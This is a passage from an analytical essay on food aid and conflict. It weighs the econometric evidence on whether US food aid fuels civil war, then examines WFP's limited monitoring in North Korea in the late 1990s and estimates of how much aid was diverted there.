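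Another approach is to compare many countries to see whether food aid makes wars more common or longer. A simple comparison would be misleading, because the United States deliberately sends food to countries at war. Nunn and Qian (2014), in *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict*, tried to avoid this problem by using changes in the American wheat harvest. A good harvest tends to increase food aid the following year, especially to countries that receive it regularly, and a war in Ethiopia or Sudan doesn't affect the size of the harvest.

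Nunn and Qian compared regular recipients with occasional ones after good and bad harvests, using data on about 125 countries from 1971 to 2006. They counted a country as in conflict if fighting killed more than 25 people in a year. In essence, their method divides the change in conflict after a larger harvest by the change in food aid. For example, if a larger harvest brought a country 10,000 extra tonnes of food aid and raised its risk of conflict by 3 percentage points, the effect would be 0.3 percentage points for every 1,000 tonnes. Christian and Barrett (2021) report in *The Perils of Panel IV Estimation* that Nunn and Qian found an effect of this size.

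Nunn and Qian concluded that American food aid makes civil conflict more common and longer, particularly in countries that have had a recent civil war. They found no robust effect on wars between states or on whether a civil war starts. An earlier version, Nunn and Qian (2012), did report an effect on the start of civil wars.

Even if the result is right, it does not show that fungibility is the cause. In a brief on the study, USAID describes a different route, in which rebels eat the aid or sell it to buy supplies. The harvest method measures only the combined effect of theft, sales, taxes and savings. The result has little bearing on North Korea, which had no civil war. The estimate also cannot hold for shipments as large as Ethiopia's. By early March, the United States had committed about 326,000 tonnes of food for the 1985 financial year. At 0.3 percentage points per 1,000 tonnes, that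 would raise the risk of conflict by 98 percentage points.

The most serious criticism concerns the harvests. In *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation*, Christian and Barrett (2022) point out that American wheat production, food aid and civil conflict all rose slowly and then fell over the same period. Nunn and Qian's method treats each year as an independent test, but if all three series move in one long wave, 36 years of data may contain only one or two such tests, and the waves could easily coincide by chance.

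To demonstrate this, Christian and Barrett replaced the wheat harvest with worldwide sales of audio cassettes, which also rose and fell over these years but had no plausible effect on American food aid. In a simplified version of the analysis, cassette sales gave a larger and more precise estimate of the effect of food aid on conflict than the wheat harvest did.

They also generated 1,000 series that drifted up and down at random and substituted each for the harvest. A meaningless series should show no effect on average, but the estimates tended to show aid causing conflict. Food aid and conflict had risen and fallen together, so a random series that happened to follow one usually followed the other. The estimate divides one relationship by the other, so it tended to be positive.

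Nunn and Qian's full method partly guards against this. It compares regular and occasional recipients in the same year, which cancels out anything that affects all countries equally. Christian and Barrett reply that a worldwide wave of conflict may not have affected the two groups equally. The United States sends food to countries it considers at risk of war, so regular recipients may have been more exposed to the wave for reasons unrelated to food. This is a good objection because the whole result depends on the comparison between the two groups.

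*The Robust Relationship Between US Food Aid and Civil Conflict* (2017) reports replicating Nunn and Qian's results. This supports their calculations, but a coincidence between two trends could produce the same results whenever the same years are analysed.

Christian and Barrett have also become more cautious. In a 2017 working paper, *Revisiting the effect of food aid on conflict*, they said that their results invalidated the claim that aid causes conflict. In the 2022 version, they say that the cassette result does not show that food aid has no effect. The Economic Journal published the critique in 2024 as *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation*. Their objection seems strong enough that nobody should rely on the figure of 0.3 points, but food aid may still prolong some wars.

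Little other evidence of this kind exists. Christian and Barrett cite a 2017 review by Zürcher that identified 9,413 studies relevant to development aid and violence. Only 19 had a plausible way of separating cause from coincidence, and only five of those followed several countries over time.

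## Monitoring without verification: North Korea, 1995 to 1999

A government can save money on food even when all the aid reaches the right people, and in North Korea donors could not tell whether the aid reached them. WFP had a relatively large staff there and did a great deal of monitoring, which means observing and recording how officials move, store and use aid. But it could do almost no verification, which means checking the recipient's account against evidence the recipient does not control.

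By 1999 WFP had completed four operations in North Korea and begun a fifth, each under an agreement containing its standard terms. The government promised to let WFP staff reach "all ports, stores, transshipment and distribution points" that handled WFP food, and to provide audited accounts after each operation. According to WFP's policy manual, these accounts should state how many people had received food, how much had arrived, where it had gone, what had gone missing and why, and whether the recipients were better nourished.

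GAO found that North Korea had supplied no audit reports by October 1999. Partly as a result, WFP's report to donors for 1997 was incomplete and its report for 1998 was late, although WFP admitted its reports were routinely late, often by more than a year.

The missing audits were a clear breach, but even audits delivered on time would have proved little, because the standard terms let the recipient government appoint the auditor. Only the promised access could have produced evidence that North Korea did not control.

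### From the port to the kindergarten

Suppose a ship docks with 1,000 tonnes of wheat for WFP's programme. WFP and the government's Flood Damage Rehabilitation Committee have already signed the distribution plan. The table traces the wheat inland, using findings from GAO and from *North Korea* (Bennett, 1999), a study of the programme by the independent aid consultant Jon Bennett.

| Stage | Who wrote the record | What WFP could check |
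|---|---|---|
| **Distribution plan** | WFP and the committee together | The tonnage for each county. The government gave only the number of institutions in a county, not a full list. |
| **Unloading** | North Korean officials, with a WFP officer present | The cargo itself |
| **Rail or barge journey inland** | Nobody, as far as the tracking system was concerned | Nothing, for about a week on some rail journeys |
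| **Truck to the county warehouse** | Officials at the port or rail siding, who filled in a waybill | Copies of the waybills later, but no spot checks on the road |
| **County warehouse** | The manager, who worked for the state | Papers and stock, on arranged visits to counties open to foreigners |
| **Warehouse to institution** | The manager again, since the waybills stopped at the warehouse | Sometimes, the manager's records against the institution's |
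| **Kindergarten, school or hospital** | Its staff, who kept the register | Records, stocks and premises at a place county officials had chosen, but rarely the distribution itself |

WFP could be confident about how much food came off the ship. After that, all the paperwork came from people who worked for the government. Comparing a waybill with a warehouse receipt can expose a driver who sells ten sacks on the way, because the receipt will be ten sacks short, but not a diversion that both the driver and the warehouse manager have been ordered to carry out.

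Warehouse managers received copies of the distribution plan, and WFP believed they would complain if their allotment did not arrive. This was a reasonable safeguard against theft on the road. But it relied on managers being willing to complain about their superiors, and it did not cover food sent from their own warehouses to the wrong place.

The registers at the end of the distribution chain were a particular weakness. In March 1999 European Commission officials reported that nurseries and kindergartens seemed to overstate the number of children by 25 to 30 per cent, and that hospitals greatly overstated their patients. A kindergarten that listed 130 names for 100 children would receive 30 extra rations, and its records would still match the warehouse's. Officials in Eritrea had used the same method when they entered six names for each militiaman.

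The extra names may have innocent explanations. Parents may have kept sick or hungry children at home, and a kindergarten director with too little food had good reason to exaggerate the number of children. Bennett also reports anecdotal evidence that some local managers gave food to needy families outside the programme, which he considers additional targeting rather than abuse. Giving them food was still diversion in the narrow sense, but hardly the kind that worried donors.

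Monitoring of food-for-work projects was also limited. A consortium of American charities ran 57 of these projects in 1998, and US government agencies paid it about 4.5 million dollars, partly to help with monitoring. By August it had monitored only 12. Its staff thought that officials had inflated the number of workers, and they could not determine how much food the labourers had received.

### Eight dollars a tonne

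WFP and the government set up the waybill system in 1997, when it became clear that North Korea did not have enough fuel to truck the growing volume of aid. WFP offered a fuel subsidy of $8 for each tonne moved by truck, on condition that officials documented the deliveries. Bennett calls the figure rather arbitrary, because the government would not give details of its trucking capacity or costs.

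WFP paid the subsidy in stages. The total for 1,000 tonnes of wheat was 8,000 dollars. Officials were due 2,000 dollars when they had completed the unloading forms, another 2,000 when WFP's Pyongyang office had received the full set of forms, and the last 4,000 after WFP had analysed them. By August 1999 WFP had paid more than 5 million dollars and owed another 2.6 million.

This gave a government that was desperate for hard currency a strong incentive to produce forms. Completed sets sometimes took up to four months to arrive. Bennett writes that many had "undoubtedly" been filled out in Pyongyang and had never left the capital. He cites no witness or document, so his evidence is weaker than his wording suggests, but the claim is easy to believe. The committee had to collect forms from all over a country with little fuel, and it got the rest of the money only after handing them over.

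If clerks completed the forms in the capital, that would not show that any food went missing, because an invented form looks the same whether or not the delivery took place. But if WFP could not tell which forms were invented, even the genuine ones were of little use as evidence.

Bennett gives two explanations for the system's failure, neither of which assumes that aid was stolen. Officials may have tried their best and failed because of language barriers, a shortage of staff and an unfamiliar foreign procedure. Or the government, which could report in great detail on matters it considered important, may have been unwilling to change its own procedures for WFP.

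Accounts also differ on how much of the delivery chain the forms were supposed to cover. Bennett says they were meant to show delivery to every institution on the plan, but WFP told GAO that the system mainly covered trucks from the seaport to county warehouses. WFP may have designed the system Bennett describes and settled for the smaller one.

### Three hundred visits a month

Field visits gave WFP a better chance of checking where the aid went, and by 1999 its staff were making more than 300 a month. Monitors drew up a weekly plan, and North Korean officials decided which counties on it they could visit. Once in a county, the monitors chose which warehouses to inspect and checked their paperwork. They then asked to see a type of institution, such as a kindergarten or a hospital, and county officials decided which one.

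Benjamin Nelson, GAO's director for international relations, told Congress that WFP considered it adequate to visit a 10 per cent sample of institutions (*North Korean Constraints Limit Food Aid Monitoring*, Nelson 1999). WFP wanted to choose the sample at random, but the government did not allow this.

Ten per cent of 43,000 institutions is 4,300. The table shows how many problems monitors would find in a sample of that size if some institutions were receiving less food than planned.

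| Institutions short of food | Expected number in a random sample of 4,300 | Lowest possible number if officials choose the 4,300 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 2,150 (5%) | 215 | 0 |
| 8,600 (20%) | 860 | 0 |
| 21,500 (50%) | 2,150 | 0 |
| 38,700 (90%) | 3,870 | 0 |

If a fifth of the institutions were undersupplied, a random sample would normally estimate that share to within about one percentage point. But officials choosing the sites could show monitors only well-supplied kindergartens, because 34,400 of them would be available. They could do the same even if 90 per cent were undersupplied. A clean result from a sample chosen by officials is therefore compatible with almost any amount of diversion.

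Even 30 institutions drawn at random would be more informative than 4,300 hand-picked ones. If a fifth of all institutions were short, the chance that 30 random visits would miss all of them would be 0.8^30, or about one in 800.

The right-hand column is a worst case. It would hold only if officials in every county knew which institutions were well supplied, or filled the shelves before each visit, and there is no proof that they did either. Some officials had a reason to show foreigners the worst places instead, since visible hunger might bring more aid. MSF, which left the country in September 1998, reported that many hospitals had padded their registers with "fake malnourished" children. Nobody can correct for the bias in WFP's sample, because its size and direction are unknown.

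The visits still had some value. In the counties they could enter, monitors rarely found that a consignment had failed to arrive as stated. Visits could also reveal problems. USAID officials who joined a donor review in 1997 thought the distributions they watched looked staged, and they found less food in county depots than they expected from the plan. Even when officials have chosen the site, a visit that finds a problem is good evidence, though one that finds nothing is hard to interpret.

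Sources give very different figures for how much WFP saw, mainly because they count different things. By October 1997 WFP had been to 110 of about 210 counties. A UN review said that by the end of that year WFP had visited 73 per cent of the areas that had received food, but in most cases monitors had seen only a few selected sites, often just once. Bennett says that monitors checked between 2 and 5 per cent of deliveries in 1998. In 1999 WFP estimated that 90 per cent of institutions had never had a visit. At 300 visits a month, monitors could have reached about 8 per cent of institutions in a year if they never visited the same one twice.

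Tony Hall, a congressman who had been to North Korea five times, attacked GAO's report over the last of these figures at a hearing in October 1999 (House Committee on International Relations, *U.S. Policy Toward North Korea II*, 2000). He complained that GAO had made the 90 per cent left unvisited sound like a scandal, when WFP normally checked about 5 per cent in other countries and was checking twice that in North Korea. Hall was right to defend the size of the sample, but Nelson made the more important point in reply that WFP had much more freedom in other countries to choose where to go.

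### Closed counties

Some counties were closed to monitors altogether. GAO reports that their number fell from 174 in 1996 to 49 in 1999, out of 211.

Access did not improve steadily. In April 1998 about 50 counties were still closed, and Catherine Bertini, WFP's executive director, warned the government that WFP would have to suspend operations in them. The government opened 11. In May WFP adopted a rule of "no access, no food" and cut its planned operation by 55,000 tonnes, about 8 per cent of the 658,000 tonnes it was seeking for the year. The cut was roughly the share of the 39 counties that remained closed. By October, however, 65 counties were closed. The government said the closures were temporary.

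In 1998 North Korean authorities sent at least 14,738 tonnes of WFP food to counties they had declared open, but the army then refused to let monitors in. This happened in 18 counties in May and 26 in October. The October figure equals the difference between 39 and 65, so GAO and Bennett are probably describing the same closures.

These incidents exposed a gap in the rule. Although WFP could refuse to supply a county it knew was closed, it could not take food back from one that closed after the trucks left but before the monitors set out. The October closures came five months after WFP adopted the rule. That same month, the US State Department said that no American food aid was distributed if it could not be monitored.

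WFP responded by withholding 117,901 dollars in fuel subsidies, or 8 dollars for each of the 14,738 tonnes. Benjamin Gilman, the committee's chairman, valued the food at about 5 million dollars, so the government lost a little over 2 per cent of the food's value. This was barely a penalty, since WFP was only declining to pay for a journey it had not approved. Deducting the same tonnage from later shipments would have been a stronger deterrent, although it might have left hungry people with less food.

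Gilman told the hearing that the authorities had diverted this food to "military counties", but the evidence does not establish that. The government broke its promise of access, but nobody outside North Korea knows who ate the food, and civilians in a closed county were presumably hungry too. WFP made the opposite mistake by not recording the food as lost or stolen, when it should have recorded its fate as unknown. The quantity was about 2 per cent of what WFP was seeking that year, so even if soldiers ate all of it, most of the programme's food went elsewhere.

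The rule also may not have achieved much. ReliefWeb's *WFP denied access to NK nuclear, missile sites and work camps* credits it with WFP's branch office in the north-eastern city of Chongjin. But Bennett says that WFP already had five branch offices in March 1998, two months before the rule, and his list includes Chongjin. If his figures and GAO's are comparable, the number of closed counties fell by 124 between 1996 and April 1998, before Bertini's threat, and by only one more by 1999. The earlier fall came while the programme was growing rapidly, so the prospect of food probably opened more counties than the threat of losing it.

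The rule may still have been right. It stopped WFP from knowingly sending food to places it could not monitor, and some of the food withheld from the closed counties may have reached them anyway. Monitors found that larger quantities were going to neighbouring counties, whose managers could have passed some on. In August 1999, when the government would not let monitors into nine counties, WFP redirected those counties' food to pregnant and breastfeeding women in places it could visit.

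### Security and patience

North Korea was technically still at war with South Korea, where 37,000 American troops were stationed, and the United States was supplying most of the food. The government viewed all data in terms of national security and thought even basic social statistics could help its enemies, according to *Overcoming Humanitarian Dilemmas in the DPRK (North Korea)* (Smith 2002). The list of institutions that WFP wanted would have shown how many children lived in each district. The government had apparently left its soldiers out of its census tables, so it was unlikely to hand over the list willingly.

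Security is also a plausible reason for closing many of the counties. ReliefWeb's title refers to nuclear sites, missile sites and work camps, and the October closures came after North Korea launched a missile over Japan at the end of August, which had raised tension in the region. WFP and American charities also suggested that the government was hiding the places where hunger was worst, and both explanations may be true.

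But security is a poor explanation for some of the other restrictions. If foreigners could safely visit a kindergarten that county officials had picked, they could probably have visited another one nearby. A report on how much WFP wheat had gone missing would not obviously have helped an enemy.

The government also controlled the monitors. It assigned WFP's local staff, and it tied the number of visas to the amount of food arriving without stating a formula. WFP wanted 25 to 30 international staff for its 1997 programme but had eight halfway through. The government preferred individual American monitors to stay no longer than six months, so they tended to leave just as they were becoming useful. The charities' 1997 team complained that official translators "covered up" things the team was not supposed to see. Gilman asked at the hearing why the UN team had no Korean speakers, and the witness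 could not tell him.

Smith, who worked for WFP in North Korea from 2000 to 2001, argues that patience was gradually overcoming these obstacles. In 1995 the few international staff had to stay in one Pyongyang hotel and travel to the field by train. By 2001 there were more than 100 foreign aid workers, and WFP's staff were driving to the field every day. Nancy Lindborg of Mercy Corps, one of the American charities, made a similar case to Congress. She said that outside monitoring was completely foreign to North Korean officials, who saw it as a threat, but that each mission had won a little more access by building relationships with them. Some officials still resented it, and told one agency that they accepted monitoring in order to get food but were less happy to be given food so that outsiders could monitor them.

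The case for patience is fairly strong on the number of counties and visits but weaker on verification, since monitors still had to give a week's notice of a visit in 2001. Smith found that most agencies that had stayed in North Korea for some time saw improvement, but this sample is skewed because several agencies that saw too little improvement had left. The gains were also reversible. In *World Food Programme Press Conference on the DPRK*, WFP's Tony Banbury describes the government imposing new limits, and according to PBS News Hour's *WFP Reaches Deal to Expand Food Aid to North Korea* (2008), WFP could monitor only 50 counties before a new agreement that June.

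### No evidence of diversion

WFP and the State Department told GAO that there was no evidence of significant diversion to the army or the elite. They were confident that WFP could account for the food, and the American charities also believed that most of it was reaching the right people. GAO agreed that there was no evidence of significant diversion, but added that there was also no evidence that the proper amount was reaching the intended recipients. It concluded that there was "insufficient evidence either way".

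WFP was confident partly because, it said, strict discipline and respect for the state made theft unlikely. That is a good argument about storemen, but discipline also makes it easier for officials to reassign food, because everyone who handles it follows orders. WFP had a better argument that the army had little reason to take the wheat that foreigners were trying to count. Soldiers and party officials had first claim on the national harvest, which was mainly rice, and the army also grew its own food. They could also use unmonitored aid from China and other countries, which Hall put at 400,000 to 500,000 tonnes.

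However, not all of the aid was food that the elite would turn down. By WFP's own figures, rice rose from 17 per cent of food aid in 1996 to 31 per cent by the middle of 1998. Aid could also allow the government to give more of the harvest to the army. Brad Sherman, another congressman, suggested at the hearing that officials could take all the grain a village grew and replace it with aid without breaking any rule. Nelson agreed that this might happen, but said that GAO had not tried to measure it.

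Hall's strongest evidence was his own observation that children were visibly healthier than on his earlier trips. He also said that none of the 25 or 30 aid workers he met on each visit could give him an example of diversion when he asked. WFP's monitors reported better attendance at schools and kindergartens that received food. These reports make it likely that much of the food reached children in the places foreigners could visit. They are weak evidence about the counties foreigners could not enter, and no evidence of whether children received all of their ration or half of it.

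Hall also accused GAO of investigating North Korea by going to Rome, where WFP has its headquarters. GAO had planned to visit North Korea in August 1999, but the North Korean government refused the day before the trip, saying that WFP was already monitoring the food adequately. Hall thought GAO should have applied again, as he had done after several refusals. A visit would have been useful, as Nelson admitted, but GAO's staff would have seen the same kind of selected sites as everyone else. GAO also faced a complaint that one of its investigators had once applied unsuccessfully for a job at WFP. Nelson confirmed the application and said that GAO had looked into the allegation of bias and found no merit in it. GAO's conclusion did not depend on the investigator's opinion, since WFP acknowledged that it could not make random checks.

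Hall had a stronger argument when he warned that demanding proof could rule out aid in most famines, because open societies rarely have them. GAO wanted the State Department to press for more access and, if North Korea's cooperation remained unsatisfactory, to consider whether American policy should change, but it had not recommended ending the aid. "Insufficient evidence either way" seems the right verdict on the monitoring. That verdict is consistent with thinking that the food aid should have continued, and with the widely differing estimates of diversion that others later produced.

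A nutrition survey might have helped settle the matter, because investigators can weigh children without tracking food aid. WFP, the UN children's agency UNICEF and the European Union carried one out in September 1998. The government chose 30 counties and four districts in each, and the survey teams picked 30 households in every district, 3,600 in all. The teams had to name the households the evening before, and could not be sure they were taken to the right ones. The survey also left out 82 counties. Even so, it was much closer to a random sample than the monitoring visits were. It found that about 16 per cent of children were acutely malnourished and 62 per cent were stunted.

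A single survey could not show whether aid was making a difference, so WFP repeatedly asked to do another. By October 1999 the government had not agreed. A second survey would not have shown where the wheat went, and any improvement in children's health could have come from a better harvest or more Chinese grain. But if children had been no better nourished after another year and hundreds of thousands of tonnes of food, donors would have had good reason to ask where it had gone.

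## How much food was diverted in North Korea

In 1999 GAO found too little evidence to say whether much of the aid had gone to people it was not meant for. In February 2001 Jean Ziegler, the UN's special rapporteur on the right to food, wrote that the army, the secret services and the government were taking most of the aid. Good Friends, a South Korean aid organisation, estimated that half was going to the army, favoured offices and state factories. Haggard and Noland put the share at about 30 per cent. WFP said it had no evidence that the army was taking its food.

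These answers do not all concern the same food. Ziegler wrote about international aid in general, and the Good Friends estimate covered aid that came with few conditions or none. If a donor has not said who should get the food, giving it to soldiers is not diversion in the narrow sense. WFP referred only to its own food. Haggard and Noland counted aid as diverted if it reached the elite, other people outside the target groups, or the market.

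### Where the 30 per cent came from

For their 2005 report, Haggard and Noland interviewed people from official agencies and charities who knew the relief effort well. The interviewees, who wanted to stay anonymous, estimated that 10 to 30 per cent of aid was diverted. The report's summary gives a higher figure of up to half, which matches the Good Friends estimate rather than the interviews. In their 2007 book, Haggard and Noland put diversion at roughly 30 per cent of all aid by 2005, and thought the losses might have been higher in earlier years, when monitoring was worse.

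Haggard and Noland chose the top of the interview range partly because the controls were so weak. Big retailers like Walmart, with electronic stock systems, lose about 2 per cent of their goods to pilfering. Haggard and Noland would have been astonished if forty foreigners who spoke no Korean could match that across 40,000 outlets. The comparison is a good argument against a figure near 2 per cent, but it does not help in choosing between 10 and 30 per cent.

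The interviews are also hard to assess. Feffer (2006), in *North Korea and the International Politics of Famine*, points out that they remain confidential and reports Noland's explanation that some organisations spoke of diversion, others of loss, and others of "taxes" paid to officials. The aid workers knew their own programmes better than any outsider, but most had seen only the sites that officials let them see.

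The book supports the estimate with a balance sheet that compares the grain available from harvests, imports and aid with the amount that farmers kept and the PDS handed out. People must have obtained the rest through markets or barter. Haggard and Noland then assume that between 10 and 50 per cent of WFP's food, excluding food-for-work, leaked from the rationing system into markets. For 1999 to 2003, consumers would have relied on markets for 42 per cent of their food if 10 per cent of this aid leaked, and 52 per cent if half did. WFP's household surveys and refugees' accounts also suggested that people were buying a lot of their food, so Haggard and Noland consider large-scale diversion consistent with the other evidence.

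But the diversion rate is an assumption in this calculation, and it barely affects the result. Each extra 10 percentage points of diversion adds only 2.5 points to the market's share, so even with no diversion the share would be about 40 per cent. Nobody knew the market's actual share to within a few points, so the balance sheet cannot show whether 10, 30 or 50 per cent of aid was diverted. Haggard and Noland present it only as a plausibility check. The 30 per cent estimate is an informed judgement based mostly on the interviews.

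### Why officials might sell the food

Anyone who controlled grain could make a great deal of money by selling it in the market. In 1998 maize cost 0.06 won a kilogram through the PDS and nearly 40 won in the market, or 660 times as much. The government raised the PDS price in July 2002, and by 2003 maize cost 24 won through the PDS and 116 won in the market, less than five times as much.

The incentive to divert food fell much less than those multiples suggest. An official who bought maize at the ration price and sold it in the market kept nearly all of the sale price as profit in 1998 and 79 per cent of it in 2003. An official who took the grain without paying kept the full sale price in both years.

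County officials ran the warehouses, and inflation was quickly eroding their salaries. Haggard and Noland therefore think that local officials, army units and people who transported grain did most of the diverting without orders from Pyongyang, which they call decentralised diversion. This fits with what WFP reported in 2004, that county authorities were buying and selling grain among themselves, although some of that trade may have evened out local shortages.

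Officials also redirected aid for reasons other than profit. In 2003 a European Union adviser discovered that therapeutic milk meant for three provincial hospitals had gone to homes for babies in two cities. The milk can kill a child if staff give it incorrectly, but the officials may well have thought the babies needed it. Estimates of diversion that cover such cases therefore include more than theft.

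### Sealed sacks in the market

Films from inside North Korea show that at least some aid was on sale. RENK, a Japanese group, supported North Koreans who filmed markets with cameras hidden in bags. Their footage from the northern city of Hyesan in August 2003 showed grain in sacks marked as aid. As in Ethiopia, marked sacks alone proved little, as sacks could be reused, and WFP's Asia director had heard of some being used as tablecloths.

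A July 2004 film from the north-eastern city of Chongjin is much better evidence. It shows unopened bags of rice from South Korea, USAID, WFP and the Red Cross on sale for 430 won a kilogram, about ten times the official price. One vendor said the rice was aid for Ryongchon, a town near the Chinese border where a train had exploded that April.

Haggard and Noland argue that nobody could have moved the rice so far without help from fairly senior officials or the army. However, the vendor claimed to have gone to Ryongchon to get it. A private trader may have bought it there, but would still have needed transport and probably somebody's permission. The trip could have been worthwhile, since maize cost 200 won a kilogram in Pyongyang that August and at least 450 in Chongjin.

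The films also do not show who first sold the food. Smith, in *Intelligence Failure and Famine in North Korea*, thought it very likely in 2004 that households were swapping and selling aid. That would not be diversion if those households were the intended recipients. Families would seldom have had sealed sacks to sell, so those more likely came from officials. But nobody can tell from a few stalls what share of the aid reached the markets.

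### What refugees had seen

Haggard and Noland describe a survey by Chang of nearly 1,000 refugees. Only 63 per cent had heard of foreign food aid, and 7 per cent of those said they had received any, which is less than 5 per cent of the whole sample. When asked who received most of the aid, 98 per cent said the army. WFP was trying to feed about 30 per cent of the population at the time, so if the refugees were typical, most of its food did not reach the people it was meant for.

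Haggard and Noland rightly do not draw that conclusion. Most refugees came from the north-east, where the famine was worst, and people with enough to eat had less reason to leave. Many refugees may also have eaten aid without knowing it, since it passed through ordinary ration centres and schools. The 98 per cent figure measures what refugees believed about the army, and few of them could have known how much food it received.

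MSF presented more detailed testimony at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives in 2002. A 23-year-old man said he often went to the port of Chongjin and had seen foreign ships unloading grain. He said senior party members took the food home and sent their wives to sell it, which is the kind of diversion Haggard and Noland describe. A miner's evidence is worth much less, because he was repeating rumours that 80 or 90 per cent of the food went to the army and that factories made gunpowder out of rice.

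Terry (2001), in *The Deadly Secrets of North Korea*, an essay for MSF's research centre, wrote that none of the refugees had ever tasted the aid. One woman whom MSF interviewed in April 2001 remembered receiving 3 kilograms of American maize on Kim Il Sung's birthday in 1997. The amount was small, but her account suggests that Terry's claim was too broad.

Human Rights Watch's *A Matter of Survival* cites a better-placed witness, who had worked for ten years in an office that bought and distributed grain. He told South Korean researchers that foreign grain went mainly to high-ranking officials. However, he may have been describing Chinese grain as well as WFP's, and he is unlikely to have known what happened in every county.

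Human Rights Watch also cites a 2004 survey of 4,800 households inside North Korea, in which a quarter named WFP as a source of their staple food. Two government agencies conducted the survey with WFP and UNICEF, so some people may have given the answer they thought officials wanted. Both surveys are probably biased in opposite directions. Neither gives a diversion rate, because a household that received half its ration would still count as having received food.

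### Did the army need WFP's food?

There is little reason to accept Ziegler's claim that most aid was being diverted. Feffer traced the claim largely to documents from Action Against Hunger, a French charity that left North Korea in 2000, and found that they did not mention diversion. According to Smith, the charity had found that few children in the nurseries were malnourished but many in the orphanages were, and that attendance at the nurseries was low. It suspected that some of the hungriest children attended no institution at all. Those children would have missed out even if all the nurseries' food had arrived. Ziegler later qualified his statement after talking to WFP.

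The Good Friends figure is also a poor guide to what happened to WFP's food. By that figure, 30 per cent of the aid went to the armed forces, 20 per cent to special offices and state factories, and half to general distribution. Haggard and Noland say it came from an internal government document about South Korean aid, which they could not authenticate. Feffer says it covered all foreign aid, including China's, and relied on a single eyewitness. They may be describing different reports. Either way, much of this food came from donors who had not reserved it for particular people.

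In 2002, WFP still argued that the army did not need its maize and wheat. John Powell, WFP's regional director, told the House hearing that the army took what it wanted from the national harvest "up front, in full". Smith made the same argument in Carnegie Council's *The North Korean Food Crisis* (2002), saying the elite would not touch donated food. She accepted that some soldiers probably ate foreign aid, but thought it much more likely that this food came from China or South Korea.

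Haggard and Noland largely agree. They quote Powell with approval and doubt that the leadership sent large amounts of WFP food to the troops. They also report an anonymous WFP official's account of a bargain in which the army had access to Chinese grain so that WFP could say its own food did not go to the army. The main disagreement is about how much food local officials sold.

The argument from taste is much weaker for resale, because an official does not have to like maize to sell it. In 1998 maize sold for about half the price of rice, which still brought an enormous profit.

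Although the army had first claim on the harvest, not every soldier ate well. A soldier who escaped in 2005 told Human Rights Watch that his unit, which was working at a power plant, usually got about three spoonfuls of grain a meal. Half a dozen men died of malnutrition, and the unit shrank from 100 to about ten in two years. Hungry soldiers had good reason to steal aid, and Smith thinks some may have done so, as do Haggard and Noland. But if the government had been diverting huge amounts of food to its army, fewer soldiers should have been starving.

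In 2000 WFP stopped feeding patients in general hospitals because it was not confident that they were getting the food. Its country director, Richard Ragan, told Feffer that "spillage" of 10 per cent was common in food aid worldwide, but he was fairly confident that WFP's food in North Korea had largely gone where it should. His view is compatible with losses at the bottom of the aid workers' range.

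### What children's weights can show

If most of the food had been diverted, children should have stayed about as malnourished as they were in 1998. The table compares that year's survey with the next two, from 2002 and 2004. The 1998 and 2002 figures come from USINFO (2003), a US government information service, and the 2004 figures come from Human Rights Watch.

| Share of children who were | 1998 | 2002 | 2004 |
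|---|---|---|---|
| Underweight for their age | 61% | 21% | 23% |
| Too thin for their height (acute malnutrition) | 16% | 9% | 7% |
| Too short for their age (chronic malnutrition) | 62% | 42% | 37% |

Smith considers the first two surveys comparable and argues that the government cannot have been deliberately starving its people if children's nutrition improved this much. Haggard and Noland are more cautious, because the surveys used different methods and covered different groups of children. The share of underweight children fell by two-thirds in four years, so fast that the change in methods may explain some of the drop. But all three measures improved between 1998 and 2002, so children probably were eating better.

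The children could have been eating better for several reasons. Smith concedes that the government may have fed them from the harvest, or that their parents may have found more food on their own. Cereal production in 2001 was 38 per cent higher than in 2000, a very bad year. By 2004, 26 per cent of children in Pyongyang were too short for their age, compared with 47 per cent in the eastern province of South Hamgyong. Officials may have favoured the capital, but the shortage of farmland in the east could also explain some of the gap.

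The surveys are even less useful for choosing between moderate estimates of diversion. If officials had sold 30 per cent of the food, kindergartens would still have received 70 per cent of a very large amount, and hungry children would probably have gained weight. If officials had sold 10 per cent, the children might have gained slightly more, but no survey of this kind could detect the difference. 38 North's *Newsweek's Misfire on Aid Monitoring in North Korea* (2021) also cites changes in stunting as a sign that aid helped, while conceding that monitoring cannot guarantee that nobody diverts any aid, and the nutrition data cannot support a much stronger conclusion.

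### Selling 30 tonnes out of 100

Suppose WFP sends 100 tonnes of maize to a county. Officials deliver 70 tonnes as planned and sell the other 30. In the local market, farmers and traders normally sell 300 tonnes at 200 won a kilogram, the Pyongyang price in August 2004. Assume people will eat 10 per cent more maize only if the price drops by 20 per cent, to 160 won.

Haggard and Noland explain that the effect of the sale depends on who should have received the 30 tonnes. The table shows two cases based on their reasoning. In the first, the maize was meant for orphans, who have no money. In the second, it was meant for families who also buy maize in the market and would buy 30 tonnes less if they received the free maize.

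| | Maize meant for orphans | Maize meant for families who also buy food |
|---|---|---|
| **Market price if officials deliver it** | 200 won | 160 won |
| **Market price if officials sell it** | 160 won | 160 won |
| **Who eats it if officials sell it** | People who can pay | Mostly the same families |
| **What the intended recipients lose** | 30 tonnes of food | 4.8 million won |
| **What the officials gain** | 4.8 million won | 4.8 million won |

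When officials sell maize meant for the orphans, the orphans go hungry, but the price of maize falls for everyone who buys it. Buyers save 40 won per kilogram on the usual 300 tonnes, or 12 million won in total, and farmers and traders lose the same amount. Lower prices may also discourage farmers from growing food the next year.

In the second case, selling the maize has the same effect on the price as giving it away, because honest delivery reduces demand by 30 tonnes and a sale increases supply by the same amount. The families eat as much as they would have anyway, but they pay officials 4.8 million won for food that should have been free. The poorest families might not be able to afford it, and would then be in the same position as the orphans.

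Poor transport kept much of the diverted grain near where officials sold it, so a sale could lower prices in one town and have no effect in the next. Haggard and Noland also think that diverted aid helped markets grow, because it gave traders a supply of food outside the state's control.

### Between 10 and 30 per cent

The best-supported estimate is that 10 to 30 per cent of WFP's food and other aid with agreed recipients was diverted in the early 2000s. A figure below 10 per cent seems unlikely, because it would mean that North Korea lost a smaller share of its food aid than Ragan considered common elsewhere, even though checks were weaker and anyone who sold the food could make a large profit. A figure above 30 per cent is possible, especially for the famine years, when WFP had few monitors and people were desperate. But the evidence for higher figures comes mainly from Good Friends' estimate,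 which covered other donors' food, and from refugees who were not typical of the population. Thirty per cent is better seen as a high estimate than a central one.

Since WFP was trying to feed about 30 per cent of the population, this range means enough food for 3 to 9 per cent of North Koreans, or roughly 700,000 to 2 million people. Hungry people probably still ate much of it, but only if they could pay for it.

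## Conditions, protest and withdrawal

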